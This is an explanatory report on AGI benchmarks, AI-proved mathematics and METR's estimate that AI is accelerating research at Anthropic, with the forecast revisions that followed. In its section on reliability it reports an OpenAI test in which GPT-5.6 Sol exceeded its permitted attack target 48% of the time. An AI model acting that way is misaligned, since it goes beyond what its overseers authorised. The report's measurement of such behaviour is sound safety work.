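| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find a rule from a few examples, in about 30 seconds for a person | About 20% (best competition entry, 2020) | 96% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
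| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combine several rules, in about 300 seconds for a person | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Play an unfamiliar game without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The program that won the 2020 ARC competition tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger did little to improve results, and even the models of early 2026 did badly unless they could reason at length before answering. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 76% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024.

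The foundation suspects that some of the later gains came from training on ARC-like data, whether or not developers intended it. A program can check an ARC solution, so a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions that pass. While solving one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think called green "3" and magenta "6", which are ARC's own codes, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) also reports that systems with similar scores can differ in cost efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

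### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has a few possible actions, but nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. The foundation keeps the games used for official scores private and deliberately made them unlike the ones it published.

To score a level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, with weights from 1 to 5, and people need 10 actions for each. An AI completes level 1 in 10 actions and levels 2 and 3 in 20 each, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, so its score for the game is

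$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.25}{15} = 15\%$$

although it finished three levels out of five. Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 therefore understate how much of a game a model has worked out.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games also doesn't mean that a typical person completes them all, because the foundation accepted a game if at least two of ten testers completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

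### Why GPT-6 Astra had two scores

A model plays these games through a harness, a program that shows it the screen and passes on its actions. OpenAI found in July 2026 that the official harness was lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest moves too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material when the record gets too long, instead of deleting moves. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

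In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for both arrangements on private games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. It still scored 96.7% with those features when its reasoning setting was turned off, so memory evidently mattered far more than extra thinking.

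The standard harness treats every company's model alike, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. But people taking the test remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so Astra's 99.9% may be the fairer comparison with them. Many reports mistakenly compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%. That is still about eight times Sol's score.

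Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had described such comparisons of learning efficiency as a main aim of the new test, and the foundation had expected people to keep their advantage. But the score counts only experience within the game, whereas Chollet's measure would also count everything relevant that Astra had learned in training. Astra's best run was also expensive, at $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the foundation had paid testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

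ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations people deal with outside a laboratory.

### Grading many abilities at once

One kind of puzzle can't test everything people mean by general intelligence. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems by both performance and breadth. An "emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the top 10% and a "virtuoso" one the top 1%, while a "superhuman" one beats everybody. The paper rates AlphaGo a virtuoso at a narrow task and the ChatGPT of 2023 an emerging AGI. Grading by level removes the need to pick a single day on which AGI arrives. But the paper doesn't list the tasks a general system must do,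 so two people using the scale can still disagree about how to rate a system.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is more specific. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the psychology of human intelligence and gives 10 points to each of ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned all 10 points in mathematics, up from 4 for GPT-4, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories.

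A total of this kind can hide such a gap, as two invented systems show.

| | Nine other domains | Storing long-term memories | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% each | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| System B | 90% each | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An employer would notice the difference within a week, because someone would have to explain the job to system A again every morning. The geometric mean, here the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, exposes the gap because a single zero makes the result zero. But it is too harsh, because a deaf person might score zero for hearing and would still have general intelligence. Whether a missing ability matters depends on what its absence prevents someone from doing, which no averaging formula can determine.

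Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) avoids a total altogether. It proposes testing ten faculties:

- perception, generation, attention, learning and memory
- reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions such as planning, problem-solving and social cognition

Researchers would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults and report where the AI ranks among them on each faculty. The resulting profile would show, for example, if a system reasoned better than 99% of adults but learned worse than 95%, a gap that an average score could hide. Under the framework, people would still have to decide how good the profile must be before they call a system AGI.

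### From FrontierMath to open problems

AI has improved most in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest section of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. OpenAI reports a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But a score of 98% leaves little room to measure further improvement, and attention has moved to problems that no person has solved.

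Several of the new claims concern Millennium Prize problems. They are easier to trust than they would once have been, because the proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel is not an AI model and that people have written versions of it in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others. Lean cannot check whether the proven statement is the famous problem or an easier one that resembles it, so people have to confirm that.

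On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 which implies that the prime numbers are spread as evenly as they could be. The proof ran to 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. They had confirmed four things:

- The statement is the one already in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had vetted it.
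- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people had found.
- Two independent tools agree that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also confirmed that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. He checked a generalised version as well, but only for one family of functions related to the original.

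This is much stronger verification than any of the other claims on Millennium problems has had.

| Claim, 2026 | What outsiders had checked by late November | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid equations (Navier–Stokes) with an outside force: OpenAI, 8 September | A Cambridge team found that the Lean code does not match the written proof, though it probably does solve the problem | A written proof that matches the code |
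| Yang–Mills theory, existence only: OpenAI, 26 October | Five physicists whom OpenAI had convened accepted the result | The 1,147-page written proof; the other half of the problem |
| Riemann hypothesis: Alpöge with Claude, 20 November | Lean specialists certified both statement and proof | An explanation that people can follow |
| Fluid equations without an outside force: Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, 20 November | Nobody outside the team had reported a check | A numerical certificate on which the proof depends |

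OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes both a written proof and Lean code. The two do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. The Yang–Mills committee told Mint, for *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, that it did not claim to understand the written proof fully. Edward Witten, who helped formulate the Yang–Mills problem, guesses that the remaining half is "pretty far off".

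The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. This is not evidence against the proof. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute's rules allow it to consider a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept the solution.

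### How much of the mathematics was Claude's

Alpöge says that he chose the approach, which builds on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, and that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied crucial steps. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admits that he is not yet expert in those parts. In August, Anthropic had reported that an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the proven minimum share of the relevant points that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. That model may have been weaker than the one Alpöge used, so the comparison does not show how much his guidance contributed.

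The proof does not show that a language model could have found the problem, judged it worth solving and picked the approach by itself. Nor does it show that only an AI could have solved it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft of a rival proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

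Lean also gives AI an unusual advantage in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that a model can propose thousands of flawed arguments and Lean will easily reject them all. Developers can also use these checks as rewards in training. The ARC Prize Foundation argued in March that reasoning models can automate a domain only if the underlying model knows enough about it and a program can mark the answers. If that is right, even impressive proofs are poor evidence of how well a model will do work that can't be marked automatically. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

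### Paid remote work and computer use

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, tests models on work that clients had paid for. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, game design and data analysis, and half of them took a person more than 11 hours. Human judges compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent at launch, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects.

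That figure is now more than a year old and predates GPT-6 Astra, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, but it is still useful to compare with other results from the same period. GPT-5, released two months before the index appeared, had a time horizon of about three hours and full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. AI systems could therefore get excellent scores on questions with definite answers and still fail at almost all whole projects.

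Agents were much better at short tasks on a computer. By the end of 2025, the best one did about as well as people on OSWorld, whose tasks include changing a setting and editing a spreadsheet. OpenAI claims on its launch page for Astra that its own model is the best in the world at using a computer. Consumers have begun to trust agents with small purchases, and the newsletter thezvi reports that these rose 80-fold in three months, from a tiny base.

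A freelance project differs from an OSWorld task in more than length. To design a kitchen, an agent has to open drawings in several formats, notice that a cupboard door will hit the oven, and keep the plan consistent with the pictures. The agent gets no automatic signal that it has finished. A client may reject the whole design for one bad mistake, so an agent that does most of each project well may still deliver almost nothing a client would pay for.

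### What may be missing

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI by 2028 or 2029 but thinks AI still lacks several abilities. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists them as continual learning, memory and consistently sound reasoning.

Continual learning means that a system gets better at its work by doing it. A new accountant learns in her first month which clients pay late and which colleague knows the tax rules, and a year later she no longer has to think about it. A language model can learn from a prompt, as GPT-3 did with its word puzzles, but it normally loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless a program stores it. Developers could retrain the weights on each day's work, but they would have to prevent the catastrophic forgetting that DeepMind found in its Atari networks, and keep the model from learning a customer's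 mistakes or repeating one customer's secrets to another.

It is unclear how much of this problem better notes could solve. Keeping its earlier reasoning and summarising old material raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9% without any change to its weights, which is encouraging. But those games take a person minutes, while a year at a company produces far more material than a model can read at once. Summaries leave things out, and the accountant can't know in January which detail will matter in November. Some skills, such as judging whether a design will please a certain client, may also be hard to write down. The evidence so far supports using notes in place of memory for hours of work, but not for months.

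Reliability is a separate problem, because a model may have an ability and still not use it every time. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and that Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a test cannot cover every situation in which an agent might exceed its instructions.

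### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks that no amount of improvement will turn language models into human-level AI. He has argued that their errors accumulate. If each token has a small chance $e$ of taking the answer irreversibly off course, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct is

$$(1-e)^n$$

With $e$ at 0.1%, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000.

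LeCun's arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often can, as the comparison of GPT-4 with o1 showed, and an outside checker can catch errors they miss. If his formula applied to a 17-million-line proof, the proof would be impossible. His argument is stronger where mistakes are hard to notice or undo, which includes much ordinary work.

LeCun's deeper objection is that the models learn from text, which describes the world only indirectly. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through her eyes as the largest language models have from all their text. He wants AI to learn what he calls a world model from video and other sensory data, so that it can predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan.

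ARC-AGI-3 is partial evidence against LeCun's view. ARC Prize found that Astra worked out compact rules for each game and used them to plan. When it could also run code, it wrote programs to predict what would happen in a maze with moving guards, then compared the predictions with the screen. That seems to be a world model in LeCun's sense, at least of a maze. But the maze is a small grid in which the same action always has the same effect. LeCun's doubts are mostly about the physical world, where a robot has to predict how a wet towel will fold, and these games do not test that.

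### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued in October 2023 that AGI had already arrived. In their *Noema* essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they pointed out that the leading language models could discuss almost any topic, do many kinds of task in many languages, handle images as well as text, and follow instructions for tasks their builders had not planned. The models made many mistakes, but so did ENIAC, the 1945 computer now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run any program, however slowly. They argued that later models would likewise get better at what the 2023 models could already do.

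In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, made a stronger case in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They could cite better models, including GPT-4.5, which judges in one Turing test took for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. Chen and colleagues argue that critics hold machines to standards they do not apply to people. They point out that no person is perfect or knows every subject, and that an intelligent alien might think quite differently from us. In their view, nobody would hesitate to call a person with these models' abilities generally intelligent.

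One reply is that their standard is too low. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of definitions, warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially. It also warns that Chollet's definition could be so tight that ARC measures a talent for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

Critics of Chen and colleagues also reject the comparison with people. An exam is a reasonable test of a human doctor because someone who passes usually has many other abilities it does not measure, such as remembering yesterday's patient. A language model may lack those abilities, so the same score is weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person. This seems right to the extent that models' abilities are uneven, and they clearly still are. In the month of the Riemann proof, the journalist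 Kelsey Piper was finding it very hard to get any model to write good detective fiction, according to thezvi.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about the word

Some of these people agree about what the models can do and disagree only about whether to call it AGI. One can check by replacing "AGI" in each person's claim with that person's definition. If both people would accept the resulting sentences, their dispute was about the word.

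| What someone may mean by AGI | Do the best models of late 2026 qualify? |
|---|---|
| Handles a wide range of mental tasks about as well as an ordinary person (Chen and colleagues) | Largely yes, if lasting memory is not a requirement |
| Matches a well-educated adult in all ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 did not; a newer model would need to store lasting memories |
| Learns any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Yes in the games of ARC-AGI-3; unproven elsewhere |
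| Does nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including projects that take months (METR) | Nobody has shown this |

Chen and METR, for example, could both accept that a model talks intelligently about nearly everything and that nobody has shown it can run a difficult six-month project alone. Chen would still call the model AGI, and METR would not. No experiment could settle their disagreement, because both would expect the same results. The choice of word still matters, because a government that hears "AGI is here" may expect unemployment that Chen's definition does not imply.

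LeCun and Hassabis disagree about what AI will be able to do, not only about terminology, and experiments can settle that disagreement. Hassabis expects AGI within a few years. LeCun expects systems built on language models to keep failing wherever they have to predict the physical world, however much their developers improve them. Developers are already training such systems to control robots, and if one learned to do housework in homes it had not been trained in, LeCun's prediction would be wrong.

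## AI-assisted AI research and the forecast revisions of autumn 2026

An AI system that could only do AI research would be narrow, but its owners could use it to develop more general systems sooner than people could alone. This prospect was the main reason Cotra brought her forecast forward in 2022. In November 2026 several forecasters moved their dates to 2027 for much the same reason, after outside investigators concluded that AI was already greatly speeding up research at Anthropic.

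### The feedback loop

If AI helps researchers build better AI, the better AI helps them more, and progress may speed up again. AI research suits this loop unusually well because much of it consists of writing code and running experiments with numerical results. A program can grade this kind of work, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can grade. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would develop their own successors with little or no human help.

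But the loop does not have to accelerate, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose a company takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its software, so that the same results need half as much computation. If each doubling lets its researchers work 1.5 times as fast, the next doubling will come sooner only if it takes less than 1.5 times as much work as the last.

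| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | 9.6 months | 7.7 months | 6.1 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.8 times as much | 14.4 months | 17.3 months | 20.7 months |

In the last row, AI makes the researchers faster at every step, yet progress slows. Anyone predicting runaway improvement therefore has to show more than that AI helps with research.

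Researchers who work faster still have to wait for experiments. If a project takes six weeks of people's work and four weeks of training runs, AI that makes the people ten times as fast shortens it from ten weeks to 4.6, and no further speedup of their work could bring it below four. A company's supply of chips also limits how many experiments it can run, so having ten times as many ideas helps little if it can only test as many as before.

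Good judgement about which ideas to test, which researchers call research taste, can make up for some of this. A researcher whose ideas work one time in 20 makes five discoveries in 100 experiments, while one whose ideas work one time in five makes 20 with the same chips. AI with excellent research taste could therefore matter more than AI that only writes code quickly. But taste is hard to train, because a direction of research may take months to produce results. In METR's November 2026 tests, models still did worse on tasks that required judgement.

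### How the capabilities index works

To find out if progress has sped up, one needs a measure that covers several years of models, and few single tests do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score per model. Epoch AI assumes that a model's result on a test follows $\sigma$, the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons:

$$p = \sigma\big(s\,(C - D)\big)$$

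- $p$ is the share of the test that the model gets right.
- $C$ is the model's capability, which becomes its score on the index.
- $D$ is the difficulty of the test, on the same scale.
- $s$ determines how quickly results on that test rise with capability.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties at once, choosing the values that best match the known results.

An invented example has three models and two tests, and both tests have an $s$ of 0.1. Model A gets 27% on the easier test and model B gets 73%, so A's capability is 10 points below the test's difficulty and B's is 10 points above it. B gets 50% on the harder test, so that test's difficulty equals B's capability. Model C gets 73% on the harder test, so it is 10 points above B and 30 above A, although A and C never took the same test.

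The units are arbitrary, set by Epoch AI's choice to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, so a steady rise in points means exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, called AECI, which also covers models it has not released. Both versions depend on tests with clear answers, so they can't measure how well a model does work that nobody knows how to grade.

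### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its employees. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal survey results, but withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff, and METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

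METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and they still disagreed among themselves.

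The main publishable evidence was AECI, on which the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers the noise in the scores under one method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (Rodriguez) reports that most of them were near 2, so the low end of that range is unusual.

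Anthropic had published its own estimate of 1.7 for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The newsletter thezvi points out that, without them, one could describe the scores as a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate.

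The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that jump still distorts the result. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and gained 19 in the most recent year. If 5 of the 19 came from the larger run, the underlying rate is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old rate. According to Rodriguez, Ord's estimate is also 1.4.

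METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Ord could accept that and still be right, because a company can increase its computation at a steady average rate while putting a lot of it into one very large run. The timing of that run makes a big difference over a period as short as a year. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

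METR's estimate also drops to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the whole field. Or the other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's gains look too small by comparison. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to resolve this with public data. Rodriguez reports that he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it.

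Faster growth in AECI also does not necessarily mean that useful work has accelerated equally. METR warns that it may have overestimated the change if progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or if models have improved less on messier tasks. It may have underestimated the change if the index misses important gains. For example, models' scores on mathematics tests are not rising much faster than before, although AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

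### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this figure very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubts they explain why it lasted. Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning on this point from the public version.

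The acceleration seems to have begun around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research work under human supervision, compared with almost none early in the year. Employees told METR that AI still contributed mainly as an assistant. One said that colleagues had found promising directions because they could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked, which suggests that testing many ideas with little effort can partly replace good judgment about which to pursue.

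In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

METR rightly treats the polls as very weak evidence. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Controlled experiments have also become difficult. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they cannot reliably time programmers who run several AI agents at once. They also suspect that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour changed who took part.

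The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different explanation. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much AI contributed. METR's statement about training computation does not rule this out, because a company can also spend more on experiments and staff. METR's researchers saw data on staffing and computing power and still favoured AI as the main cause. They had better information than the economists, but outsiders can check the economists' argument more easily.

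Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, but admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

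METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. That judgement deserves some weight partly because, according to thezvi, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold if two conditions hold:

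- It observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI that automates research, instead of more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, and it called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one indicator in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

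On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. The day before, it had written in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think this model had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true because the filing rests on the models Anthropic expects to build and its overall rate of progress, while the documentation concerns one existing model. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, though Anthropic knows more than anyone else about those future models.

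### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, worked out what a doubling would imply. She treats a model's capability as the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add up. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth. Let $s$ be the share of the old growth that came from algorithms. For overall progress to double, algorithms must improve faster by a factor of

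$$\frac{2 - (1 - s)}{s} = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

The factor is 3 if $s$ is one half and 2.5 if $s$ is two-thirds. Cotra estimates it at about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and causes of the acceleration are uncertain.

Researchers need computation for experiments to find better algorithms, so their own work has to speed up even more. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, and that the rate of discovery is proportional to

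$$\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computation for experiments}}$$

With the same computation, making discoveries two or three times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. The remaining discoveries are also harder after months of faster progress, so she raises today's figure to perhaps 10. Ten times as much labour here means each researcher does ten days of work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

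Cotra observes that her figure is surprisingly close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but it depends heavily on how she combines labour and experiments. A tripling would need 27 times as much labour if experiments mattered twice as much as labour, but only about 5 times as much if labour mattered twice as much as experiments.

If other evidence makes it hard to believe that AI has made researchers ten times as fast, a sceptic can also run the calculation backwards and conclude that AI probably has not doubled the pace of progress.

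METR looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of chips, data or ideas, and found no significant ones. It is not confident about this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment. If progress continued at twice the old rate, the next year would bring two years' worth. If the pace doubled again after six months, the year would bring three years' worth, and if it immediately fell back to the old rate, one. METR's measurement of the past year is consistent with all three possibilities.

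### Why AI Futures moved to 2027

In August the AI Futures Project had thought the world was moving at 70–90% of the speed in its scenario *AI 2027*. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress by an amount the scenario had placed five months later. They combined two of METR's numbers. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, which is 0.9 more than the old rate, and METR attributed about 80% of the increase to AI:

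$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$$

They rounded this to 1.7. Other figures for the total acceleration lead to quite different answers.

| Total acceleration | Speed-up due to AI, if AI caused 80% of the increase |
|---|---|
| 1.3 (low figure that would not surprise METR) | 1.24 |
| 1.4 (Ord's reading, or all developers) | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate from AECI) | 1.72 |
| 3 (high figure that would not surprise METR) | 2.6 |

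The forecasts are for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, defined as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. Now every forecaster on the team expects it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would be close to AGI in METR's sense, whereas a superhuman AI researcher would still be narrow if it could only do research.

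Lifland and colleagues used several methods.

| Method | What the forecasters did | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extended employees' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extended the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
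| Uplift per index point | Estimated how much more each further point on the index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Assumed that improvements in software alone lead to runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered simulation | Kept only those runs of their own model that matched METR's result | Median of February 2027 |

The earliest date comes from the filtered simulation. The team's model contains many uncertain quantities, such as how quickly research taste improves, and each run uses different values for them. The forecasters kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026, then looked at when those runs reached the milestone. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

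In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The runs that survive the filter are therefore extreme, with AI improving very fast before and after that date. Filtering makes sense if METR's number is right, but it selects the wrong runs if that number is too high.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance of so large a speed-up really was 4% before METR's report. METR would find it 80% of the time if it existed, and would mistakenly find it 10% of the time if it didn't. The probability that the speed-up is real is then

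$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.8}{0.04 \times 0.8 + 0.96 \times 0.1} = 25\%$$

If METR would make that mistake only 1% of the time, the answer is 77%. Kokotajlo's old model may also have been too cautious, in which case 4% was the wrong starting point. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main result.

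### How long a task AI can do at OpenAI and Google

Naam bases his objection to these forecasts on internal data from two other companies. In September, OpenAI published its AI's success rates on real research tasks of different lengths, and in November it published a longer and more detailed series. Google published a similar chart, for a single period, with Gemini 4 Argon. The AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that were about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

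When Naam converted scores on the capabilities index into time horizons, he got tasks of roughly nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and six hours, 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the work may be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four for other causes, such as vague instructions and tasks that no program can grade.

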